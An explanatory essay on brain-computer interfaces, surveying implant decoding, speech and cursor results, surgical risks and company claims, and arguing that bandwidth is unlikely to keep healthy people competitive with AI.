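A nerve cell sends a message by firing, which produces a voltage pulse about a thousandth of a second long. A nearby electrode can pick up the pulse. Surgeons usually place electrodes in or near the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, because its cells still fire when a paralysed person tries to move a hand. *The Merge*, Vance's profile of Neuralink's first patient, describes the company's operation. A surgeon removes a circular piece of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex. A device the size of a coin then sends the signals to a computer wirelessly.

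Software called a decoder turns the pulses into commands. To train it, researchers record the pulses at each electrode while the patient imagines moving a cursor in various directions. Suppose electrode A picks up 40 pulses a second when she imagines moving right and 10 when she imagines moving left, and electrode B does the opposite. A simple decoder subtracts B's rate from A's. A result of 30 moves the cursor right, and −30 moves it left at the same speed. Real decoders combine signals from hundreds of electrodes in more complicated ways, but they also match patterns of activity to intended movements.

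Speech decoders rely on brain activity for the movements of talking. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes a woman whose disease has made her speech hard to understand. When she tries to make a "p" sound, her brain still produces the activity for it. Software identifies the sounds from this activity, and a language model assembles them into likely words and sentences. The language model corrects many errors, but it can also replace an unusual sentence she intended with a more common one.

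Implants can also send signals into the brain, using small currents that make nearby cells fire. This is harder to do usefully than reading signals. A decoder can work from a reliable link between a pattern of brain activity and an intention, even if nobody understands why the link exists. To put a fact into someone's memory, engineers would have to know which cells to activate and in what order, and nobody knows this for even a simple fact. One electrode also activates many cells at once, which makes it hard to activate only the right ones.

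The best results so far come from senses whose nerve pathways scientists understand fairly well. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, have given some hearing to more than a million people. Neuralink hopes to produce sight with Blindsight, an implant that would send camera images to the brain's visual area. NDTV Profit quotes Musk claiming in October 2026 that it was ready and only waiting for regulators. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, a French news article, reports that nobody has received the implant and that the company has published results only from monkeys.

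Alexander (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, reports that a stroke patient used an implant from the German company CorTec to control a computer, while the same implant stimulated the brain to help the patient recover movement. The stimulation was a treatment and did not deliver information from the computer.

### Moving a cursor

Researchers usually measure cursor control in *bits per second*, a measure of how much information passes through a channel each second. The user picks out highlighted squares on a grid, and a common formula for the score is:

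bits per second = log₂(number of squares − 1) × (right choices − wrong choices) / seconds

On a grid of 900 squares, each correct choice counts for about 9.8 bits, so someone who makes one correct choice a second and no mistakes scores about 9.8 bits per second.

Scores have risen quickly. According to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study reached 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second. In October 2026 Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32, which would mean about seven correct choices every six seconds on the 900-square grid. *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an account of the company's progress on the fan site Tesla North, gives a range of 8 to 10 bits per second for able-bodied people using a mouse.

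Neuralink said the record beat most able-bodied people. ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news site, notes that nobody has independently checked this comparison and that the company published the result in a technical update, not a peer-reviewed study. Neuralink also compared the best score by an implant user, who may practise for hours a day, with the typical score of people who have probably never practised the test. The result is still impressive. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, used to control a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. An implant that matches a mouse would add almost nothing for someone whose hands work.

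In *Think Fast*, the company Paradromics claims a much higher figure of more than 200 bits per second, from a test in sheep. The implant recorded from the hearing area of the brain while the researchers played sounds, so the figure measures how much information the hardware can pick up, not how fast a person could express a choice.

### Speaking and typing

University groups have published the most thoroughly documented speech results. Willett and colleagues decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement (*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, 2023). Metzger and colleagues did the same for a woman paralysed by a stroke, using electrodes on the surface of the brain (*A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control*, 2023). Card and colleagues worked with a man with ALS who used his implant for more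 than 248 hours over about eight months (*An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, 2024).

Neuralink's claim, which the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*, is based on one participant's first week.

| Result | Words a minute | Wrong words | Peer-reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 62 | 24% | Yes |
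| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 78 | 25% | Yes |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 32 | 2.5% | Yes |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | No |

Each row describes one person. Ordinary English conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

The rows aren't strictly comparable, although Neuralink's result looks like the best combination of speed and accuracy. Errors depend heavily on how many words the software can choose from, which was 125,000 for Willett and Card but only about 1,000 for Metzger. Card's 32 words a minute comes from conversations at the participant's own pace, while the error rate comes from sentences he was asked to say. A first-week result might improve with practice, or it might come from an unusually good participant.

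Typing is slower but can be very accurate. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system that works out which keys people are trying to press with paralysed fingers. The faster of its two users typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of words wrong.

Researchers are also trying to decode imagined words, because attempting to speak can exhaust someone with weak muscles. Paradromics (2026) says that its first participant's brain activity shows distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech. In a study of four people published in *Cell*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) decoded imagined sentences with up to 74% of words correct. They also picked up some of what participants said to themselves while counting, although nobody had asked the participants to use inner speech. The software is a long way from reading private thoughts,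 but an implant for imagined speech will need a reliable way to ignore words its user doesn't want to share. In the same study, requiring the user to imagine a password before decoding began worked well.

In autumn 2026 Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a speech-trial participant with ALS and connected his implant to Grok, a chatbot from another of Musk's companies. He could say a command in his head, and Grok would carry it out on his computer. He also phoned his wife in a synthetic voice. Chip's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), a Polish technology report, stresses that these are prototypes that one person has tried, with no published data on speed or reliability. The implant gave him a way to instruct an AI agent, as a keyboard does for other people. Grok still ran outside his head, and nothing suggests that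 he could do more of the tasks himself afterwards.

Reading signals from the brain may not always require surgery. Meta trained software to decode sentences from the brain activity of nine volunteers, who each spent ten hours typing in a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields. But these volunteers could move their fingers, and this kind of scanner needs a shielded room.

### Who has an implant

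Electrodes that go deeper into the brain pick up clearer signals but do more damage going in. Neuralink's threads enter the brain tissue. The company had 12 users in September 2025, and Reuters reported 21 trial participants in January 2026. By late November it had more than 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first *pivotal* trial, the kind of larger study regulators use to decide whether a device can be sold. The trial will be open to people with ALS. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the company did not say how many people will take part or when the trial will end, and that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant. In July 2024, according to Clubic, Musk predicted about a thousand patients by 2026.

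Paradromics also puts electrodes into the brain tissue, more than 400 of them. The FDA authorised its first long-term trial in November 2025, and a surgeon in Michigan implanted the first device in June 2026. The trial plans to recruit up to ten people. Paradromics later said that participants no longer had to live within four hours' drive of one of the trial's three hospitals. The company's early price estimate is $150,000 to $250,000 per device.

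Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film of electrodes that sits on the surface of the brain without piercing it. By April 2025 surgeons had placed it temporarily in 37 patients, and the FDA had cleared it to stay in place for up to 30 days. It is useful for mapping the brain during an operation, but it is not yet a permanent implant.

A surgeon can place Synchron's implant without opening the skull, by passing a mesh tube through the jugular vein in the neck until it rests in a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. MedTech Dive reports that doctors placed it accurately in all six patients in the American study. Ten people, including Australian volunteers, received the first version and have used it to send messages and shop online. In 2026 Synchron began testing a wireless version with fewer electrodes, then paused recruitment because of a fault in the cable that carries the signals. Infobae's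 *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), which relays a report by *WIRED*, says the company made the decision itself and found no safety problem. Some participants had already received the new version.

China may be ahead in getting a product to patients. TechRadar's *Neuralink's brain-computer interface chip is progressing to an FDA-approved trial* reports that one Chinese implant is already on sale and helps people with limited movement to operate a robotic glove. The description fits NEO, a device developed at Tsinghua University whose electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain. NEO does a simpler job than Neuralink's implant, so being on sale first doesn't mean its makers are better at decoding brain signals.

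Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to found, has no device in use. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI invested about $250 million in the company, which plans to reach nerve cells with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026), an Italian newspaper article, explains that ultrasound would be a poor substitute for a computer mouse because it detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind nerve activity. The company may also need hardware under the skull, because bone distorts the sound, and solid results are probably more than a decade away.

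### Memory and thinking

Brain stimulation to improve memory comes closest to what people usually mean by a brain upgrade. Researchers have tested it mainly on people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had already implanted electrodes to find where their seizures begin.

In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson and colleagues (2018) showed pictures to a small group of these patients, who had to pick each one out from several others after a short delay. The researchers recorded activity in the hippocampus when patients answered correctly and mathematically modeled how activity in one group of its cells led to activity in another. They then stimulated the second group with the pattern the model predicted. Short-term memory was 37% better than on trials without this stimulation, and memory for the pictures after a longer delay was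 35% better.

Related studies have had less consistent results. In 2024 members of the same team tried a simpler version, with one fixed pattern for each type of picture, in 14 adults with epilepsy. Memory changed detectably in only about 22% of the combinations of patient and picture type, and some of those changes were for the worse. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated another part of the brain in 25 patients, but only when recordings suggested that a patient was about to fail to store a word. The patients remembered 15% more words, which is about half a word more for someone who normally remembers 4 words from a list of 12. Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring area in 49 patients without timing the stimulation in this way, and memory got worse.

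There is some evidence that implants can help after brain injury. Kahana and colleagues (2023) tested the timed method on eight people with a history of such injuries and found 19% better recall. Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation in traumatic brain injury*, implanted electrodes in the thalamus of six people who had lived with the effects of a moderate or severe injury for 3 to 18 years. The thalamus is a relay deep in the brain that helps keep the areas used for planning and attention active. The five people who finished the study were on average 32% faster than before the operation on a test that involves joining numbers and letters in alternating order.

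A study of five people without a comparison group can't establish much, especially since people usually get faster at a test when they repeat it. The researchers planned to check whether the stimulators were responsible by secretly switching some of them off. Two of the five refused to risk losing the stimulation, as some of METR's developers refused to work without AI. One of the other three had the stimulator switched off and became 34% slower within three weeks, which is encouraging but comes from a single patient.

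Stimulation doesn't help every damaged brain. In a trial of 42 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, those whose stimulators were on declined about as much over a year as those whose stimulators were off.

No study has shown that an implant improves reasoning or learning in healthy people. Hardly anyone has tried, because ethics committees won't approve brain surgery on healthy volunteers for an uncertain gain. In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his own healthy brain, but he did it to study speech rather than to improve his thinking. He woke up unable to speak. His speech came back, but surgeons later had to remove the electrodes because the wound would not close. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, says that Neuralink plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030.

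Results in patients are a poor guide to how implants would affect healthy people. Stimulation may work by making up for a fault, the way glasses correct short sight but do nothing for someone who already sees well. Ezzyat's method seemed to help patients' memory at its weaker moments, and stimulation could do the same for healthy people, but nobody has tested this.

### Surgery and fading signals

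Putting electrodes into the brain can cause bleeding, infection and seizures. Deep brain stimulation, a much more established operation, causes bleeding in the brain in roughly 1–3% of patients. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*, an Indian news report, says Neuralink's trials had produced no serious adverse events by January 2026. Even if that is correct, no serious adverse events in 21 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%.

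In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) reviewed the evidence on devices placed in brain tissue, on the brain's surface and in veins. Reported harms include wound problems, neurological complications after surgery, effects of stimulation and changes in the implant materials. Tu concluded that researchers can't yet say which design is safest, because patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, and few studies follow patients for long or examine devices after removal. A tube in a vein avoids the bleeding that needles can cause in brain tissue, but it has to stay there for years without blocking the vein.

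Implants can also stop working well. A few weeks after Arbaugh's operation, some of the threads slipped out of his brain and he lost control of the cursor. Musk later said that only 10% to 15% of the electrodes were working. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’* reports that engineers changed the software that reads the signals, and Arbaugh then did better than before. In the second patient, about 39% of the electrodes worked.

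Signals also drift without any visible fault, because electrodes shift slightly and scar tissue forms around them. Suppose electrode A in the two-electrode example starts picking up only half as many pulses. When the patient tries to move right, the decoder gets 20 − 10 = 10, and the cursor moves at a third of its old speed. When she tries to move left, it gets 5 − 40 = −35, and the cursor moves slightly too fast. She has to stop and train the decoder again.

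Neuralink says that software trained on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its users has cut this retraining from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week for some of them. University researchers have tried a similar approach with far less data. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) used 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people and improved results on eight decoding tasks.

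### When the company disappears

People with implants depend on the manufacturer for software, spare parts and advice, and they can't simply buy a rival's product. Argus II, an eye implant made by the American company Second Sight, sent images from a camera on a pair of glasses to 60 electrodes on the retina. About 350 blind people received one. The company stopped supporting it in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt the next year. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (Strickland and Harris, 2022), an investigation in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, described a woman whose implant stopped working while she was changing trains in the New York subway, and a man who needed a brain scan but could not find out from the company whether it was safe with his implant.

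A brain implant can become more important to its user than Argus II was. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an implant that warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medicine in time. She felt it had become part of her, which is close to Clark and Chalmers's claim about reliable tools. The manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money in 2013. She and her husband offered to remortgage their house to keep the device, but surgeons took it out.

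## Would an implant keep a person competitive with AI?

Today's implants replace abilities that people have lost. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expect later ones to keep healthy people from falling behind AI. People in Silicon Valley call this joining of human and machine intelligence "the merge". If it worked, it might resolve the old worries that people could become tools of computers and that depending on them weakens human ability, because a person joined to the machine would share its abilities and have some control over what it did.

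### The case for merging

Musk's argument is about how slowly people communicate with computers. In an interview from August 2024, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said that a computer can do a trillion things while it waits a second for someone to press a key. For an AI that communicates at terabits a second, he said, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". The AI might want to make people happy, but it would learn very little from them about what they want.

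He thinks people would still have something to offer much cleverer machines, because people want things. He argued that the thinking part of the brain works largely to satisfy more primitive parts, and that AI might serve human wishes in the same way. AI would have to know those wishes, so he wants to let people express themselves a thousand, or perhaps a million, times faster. He said the idea may help with AI safety but is no panacea.

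Musk also worries about power. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports his warning that people could end up like gorillas and orangutans, confined to small corners of the world by a more intelligent species. He hopes implants will spread intelligence widely, so that nobody has a monopoly on it. *Wiring the Brain for AI* quotes him as saying that even if AI is benign, people "will be left behind", and that an implant would give them the option to "go along for the ride". This is a modest hope, because keeping up with AI wouldn't by itself give people control over it.

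Altman argued in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise people might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He defined the merge loosely, to include both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun and probably couldn't be stopped. By 2025 he was writing that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

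In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil said that brains have a limited size, so people don't get smarter, while the computing power available over the internet keeps growing. He wants to connect the two, so that thoughts appear in the brain without anyone having to type. Musk's argument needs a fast link to carry messages between a person and a machine, but Kurzweil's would need a far more ambitious device, because the machine would do part of the person's thinking.

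The best reason to take this idea seriously is that faster internet connections made video calls possible, as well as delivering email sooner. If typing and talking are the slowest part of the connection between people and AI, a faster link might also allow things nobody does today.

### How fast do people produce information?

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) tested the idea that people think much faster than they can communicate. They measured human behaviour in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. They counted only what affects the result of a task, so they included which key a typist presses but not how hard she presses it.

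English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. An expert who types 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, therefore produces 10 bits per second. Here are some other speeds on the same scale:

| Activity | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary typing | 40 | 3 |
| Neuralink's speech participant, first week | 75 | 6 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
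| Talking at a comfortable pace | 160 | 13 |

These figures depend on how predictable one assumes language to be. Zheng and Meister also list an estimate of 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages, and *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on how people work with AI agents, puts the limit for speech near 20. Estimates for reading range from 28 to 45. The figure of "about 10" could therefore be wrong by a factor of four, but that matters little compared with the thousandfold increase Musk hopes for.

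Slow fingers and tongues are probably not the main limit on how fast people handle information, because people are also slow when they are only looking and remembering. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors study the cube first and then solve it without looking. In a 12.78-second record, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds studying. It takes about 65 bits to specify one of the cube's possible arrangements, so he took in nearly 12 bits per second while his hands had little to do. Contestants who memorise shuffled packs of cards or strings of digits manage between 5 and 18 bits per second.

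Zheng and Meister call the belief that our inner mind is fast "the Musk illusion". A person could think any one of a thousand things in the next second and feels as if she could think them all, but she thinks them one at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and say he could just use a telephone instead.

A thousand times 10 bits per second is 10,000 bits per second, or about 2,000 words per second. At that speed a person could dictate a 100,000-word novel in 50 seconds, but only if she could also compose it that fast.

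Musk also says that people communicate less than one bit per second averaged over a whole day. This seems right, since someone who speaks 16,000 words a day produces about 80,000 bits, and a day has 86,400 seconds. But speaking those words at a comfortable pace takes only an hour and forty minutes. People don't use speech, their fastest channel, for most of the time they are awake, so its speed probably isn't what holds them back.

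One serious reply is that Zheng and Meister ignore most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told *The New York Times* that counting the unconscious control of movements such as walking would give a much higher rate, but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks (Zimmer, 2024). Giving instructions to an AI is mostly a conscious task, so the low figure seems the relevant one.

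In the other reply, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) mostly agrees with Zheng and Meister but notes that all their measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. A faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist, but nobody has measured it. Implants could eventually settle the question. Neuralink's claimed record for moving a cursor, 11.32 bits per second, is about the same as the 10 to 12 that Zheng and Meister list for the best performance in laboratory movement tasks. If implant users reached 50 or 100 on the same test, the theory would be hard to defend.

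Musk expects far more than that. In 2024 he said Neuralink might reach a million bits per second in five years. Meeting that target by August 2029 would now require a nearly 90,000-fold increase. In October 2026 he predicted that output would "vastly exceed" the fastest speech or typing "in a few years", NDTV Profit reported.

Even if an implant could read brain signals faster, someone would have to decide which ones to send. Jiang points out that the brain prepares words and actions that a person then rejects. A man who decides not to insult his boss, for example, doesn't want the implant to send the insult. If the implant picks up more of these half-formed thoughts, he has more to review, and he can review them only as fast as he can think.

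### An hour's work with an AI

Suppose a manager spends an hour with an AI system preparing a report on why sales have fallen. She types instructions for 5 minutes, the system works for 5 minutes, and she spends the other 50 reading the results and deciding what to do. An implant that let her give instructions instantly would cut the work from 60 minutes to 55, a speed-up of 9%.

The calculation is the same for any part of the job:

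speed-up = old time / new time

| What changes | New time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions take no time | 55 minutes | 9% |
| Instructions and machine work take no time | 50 minutes | 20% |
| Reading and deciding take half as long | 35 minutes | 71% |

Halving the time she spends reading and deciding would help far more than removing the typing. To finish in half an hour, she would have to cut that time from 50 minutes to 20.

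The result depends on the invented numbers, and some work involves much more typing. Someone who spends 30 minutes of each hour giving commands, perhaps to steer a robot, could double her speed. People who can't use their hands have much more to gain. If the manager were paralysed and needed 40 minutes to type her instructions with a stick in her mouth, the work would take 95 minutes, and an implant as fast as a keyboard would bring it back to 60. An implant can make someone competitive with other people. TechInsider, a Russian technology magazine, reports that Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who speaks through an implant at 56 words a minute, has gone back to full-time work.

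Musk might reply that if the manager could tell the system everything she knew about her customers, its first answer would be better and she would have less to correct, which would shorten the 50 minutes. This is probably true, but she can already tell it more by typing for longer. If another 5 minutes of typing would save her 20 minutes of correcting, it is worth doing without an implant. An implant would add only the instructions that are too minor to be worth typing.

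AI agents weaken the case further because they do more work for each instruction. If the manager gives an agent 5 minutes of instructions, it works for eight hours, and she then spends 50 minutes on the result, giving the instructions instantly would shorten the whole job by less than 1%. The Neuralink participant who commands Grok by thought only has to think "Hey Neuralink" and then an instruction, which a healthy person can say aloud.

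*Leverage Laws* argues that there is more room to improve the flow of information in the other direction, from the machine to the person, because an agent can choose a good diagram over pages of prose. The manager might understand her falling sales in ten seconds from a chart, but need ten minutes with a report. Using the chart would cut into the 50 minutes and require only a screen.

### What would have to change instead

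An implant would therefore have to improve understanding and judgement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence* (2014), before Musk founded Neuralink. He noted that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, so the difficulty lies in making sense of the information. Sending more would do little unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved. He also doubted that healthy people would accept the risks of surgery for benefits they could get from devices outside the body.

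mdserruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, a reply to investors in consumer implants, makes a similar argument by comparing people with bonobos. Both have similar eyes, ears and hands, and differ mainly in how their brains are organised, so "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." The essay proposes a second, artificial system, built with circuits like the brain's own and developing alongside it over years. Nobody has built one.

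Another possibility is to let people follow several lines of thought at once. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. If the manager could read the report, check the figures and plan her reply simultaneously, she would save most of the 50 minutes. But engineers can't remove this limit yet, because neuroscientists don't know what causes it. A shortage of nerve cells doesn't seem to be the reason, since a circuit that can make a simple decision needs only about 2,000 simulated cells, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of the brain's surface.

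Kurzweil's idea avoids some of this by putting the extra thinking outside the skull. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he predicts that in the late 2030s tiny robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect it to digital nerve cells, eventually expanding intelligence a millionfold. No such robots exist, and he doesn't explain how they would fit new thoughts to a particular brain. Bostrom thought fitting them would be a serious obstacle, because each brain stores ideas in its own way. Skills look even harder to transfer. Jiang argues that one pianist's brain activity would be of little use to someone with different hands and no practice, because playing depends on the whole body adjusting to its own mistakes.

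If the plan worked, it would also be hard to say who had become competitive. Someone whose intelligence had grown a millionfold would do nearly all of her thinking on computers, probably ones a company owned.

### Does the person add anything?

A fast link to an AI makes a person competitive only if the two together do better than the AI alone. Chess has the longest record of such partnerships. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 without computers. A month later they drew 3–3 in a match where each could consult a computer, so the machines had largely cancelled out Kasparov's advantage.

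In a 2005 online chess tournament, players could use any software. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov later credited their skill at getting the programs to look deeply into the right positions. Eight years after a machine beat the best human player, people who knew how to use chess programs could still improve on the programs' play.

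Since then programs have become much stronger, and few players now expect a human partner to improve the best program's moves. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use programs, nearly every game is a draw. People may no longer add anything, or good play from both sides may lead to a draw, so the results don't show how much people contribute. Either way, a faster link wouldn't help, because a typical position offers about 35 legal moves and choosing one takes only about 5 bits.

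The broadest evidence outside chess is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

People working with an AI usually did better than either alone if the people were better at the task than the AI, but they usually did worse than the AI alone if the AI was better. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to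 trust the machine.

Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the comparisons tested creation. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested AI much weaker than today's. If people add least where AI is strongest, the results would probably look worse for people now.

Newer medical studies have had mixed results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors to make difficult treatment decisions. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with ordinary reference sources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that the doctors made the AI's answers better or worse.

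The public did much worse in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026). Nearly 1,300 British adults read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and what to do. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who looked for information in their usual way.

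This is the best evidence I know of for Musk's view that communication is the problem. People often left important details out of their messages, and the chatbots' replies mixed good suggestions with bad ones. But slow communication didn't cause these problems. Someone who doesn't know that a stiff neck can make a headache an emergency won't mention her neck, however fast she can communicate, so a chatbot that asked about it would help her more than an implant would.

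People still add a good deal to longer jobs. OpenAI's agents, for example, often needed human help on tasks that took several hours. People help largely by noticing when something has gone wrong and knowing what to do about it. An implant might assist with this. Jiang expects better implants to detect signals of error, attention and tiredness in the brain, so an AI could slow down when its user was confused. No one has tested whether this would help, and a button for users to press when they are lost might work as well.

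### Dependence, access and the race

Even an implant that worked could leave people worse off, because it might deepen their dependence on machines. Musk replies that people are already cyborgs, since their phones and laptops act as an extra layer of the brain. That is little reassurance given Altman's post, in which he wrote that phones "control us" and that he had a very hard time resisting what the algorithms wanted him to do. An implant would be harder to put away than a phone, because removing it would require surgery.

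Kurzweil reassures people that thinking with a connected brain will "feel the same", but that would remove the last warning that a skill was fading. A manager who writes with AI can at least see which paragraphs it wrote. If the AI's ideas felt like her own, she couldn't tell how much of the thinking she still did, and testing her without the machine would mean switching off part of her mind.

Defenders of implants can point out that people depend on pacemakers and hearing implants without complaint. Harrell depends on his implant, and it gave him back his job. What a person gains seems to determine whether dependence is acceptable. The healthy manager might gain 5 minutes an hour.

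Unequal access to implants matters only if they work well. If they made people 9% faster at some office work, it would hardly matter that only the rich had them. If they made people a million times more intelligent, people with implants would have the advantage over everyone else that AI has over humans in Musk's gorilla comparison. His hope of spreading intelligence widely therefore depends on cheap implants, but Paradromics' early price estimate is at least $150,000.

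Musk expects hundreds of millions of people to have a Neuralink implant within a couple of decades. Implants could become cheaper, as phones did, but each one requires an operation. The world has roughly 50,000 neurosurgeons, so 100 million implants would mean 2,000 operations per surgeon. A surgeon who did one every working day would need eight years and could treat nobody else. Neuralink's robot already does the most delicate part of the operation, but at that scale it would have to do nearly all of it.

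The arms race among translators who use AI could also happen with implants, and it would force people to accept surgery they don't want. If 100 rival translators all got implants, none would have an advantage over the others, and if the operation is as risky as deep brain stimulation, one to three of them would have had bleeding in the brain. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. He proposed changing the technology instead, by building machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore keep learning it from them.

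Supporters can reply that the race is already under way. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that stopping AI would take extraordinary surveillance and coercion, and that without a closer fusion of people and machines it is hard to see how humanity will keep its grasp on the world. But this assumes that fusion would give people that grasp. Altman feared a conflict between two species with different aims, and a faster connection wouldn't give them the same aims. It would help if AI systems were trying to serve people but misunderstood them, though it would do little if the systems understood people and were built to serve someone else.

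A law could forbid employers to demand implants, and sports authorities already ban drugs for much the same reason. But it would be harder to stop clients from choosing the faster translator, or armies from wanting faster pilots. Altman seems less sure than he was in 2017 that people must merge with AI. The Nation (2026) quotes him as saying in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people", not to replace them.

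### Would implants arrive in time?

Kurzweil predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that brains will be connected to computers in the late 2030s. On that timeline, people would have to stay competitive with AI for most of a decade without that connection.

Musk's conditions would also take years to meet. In the 2024 interview, he said it would make sense to consider implants for healthy people once thousands of patients had used them for years with minimal risk. Neuralink had a little over 30 users in November 2026, nearly three years after its first operation. If the number doubled every year, it would pass 1,900 in late 2032, and those users would not all have three years of use until late 2035. By then, if the trend that METR measured continues, AI will be doing much longer tasks than it can today.

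AI might speed up the research by designing better electrodes or decoders, but finding out whether an electrode still works safely after five years will still take five years. Neuralink's reported plan to start implanting healthy people by 2030 could hardly meet Musk's condition, since even its first patient will have had his implant for only six years by then.
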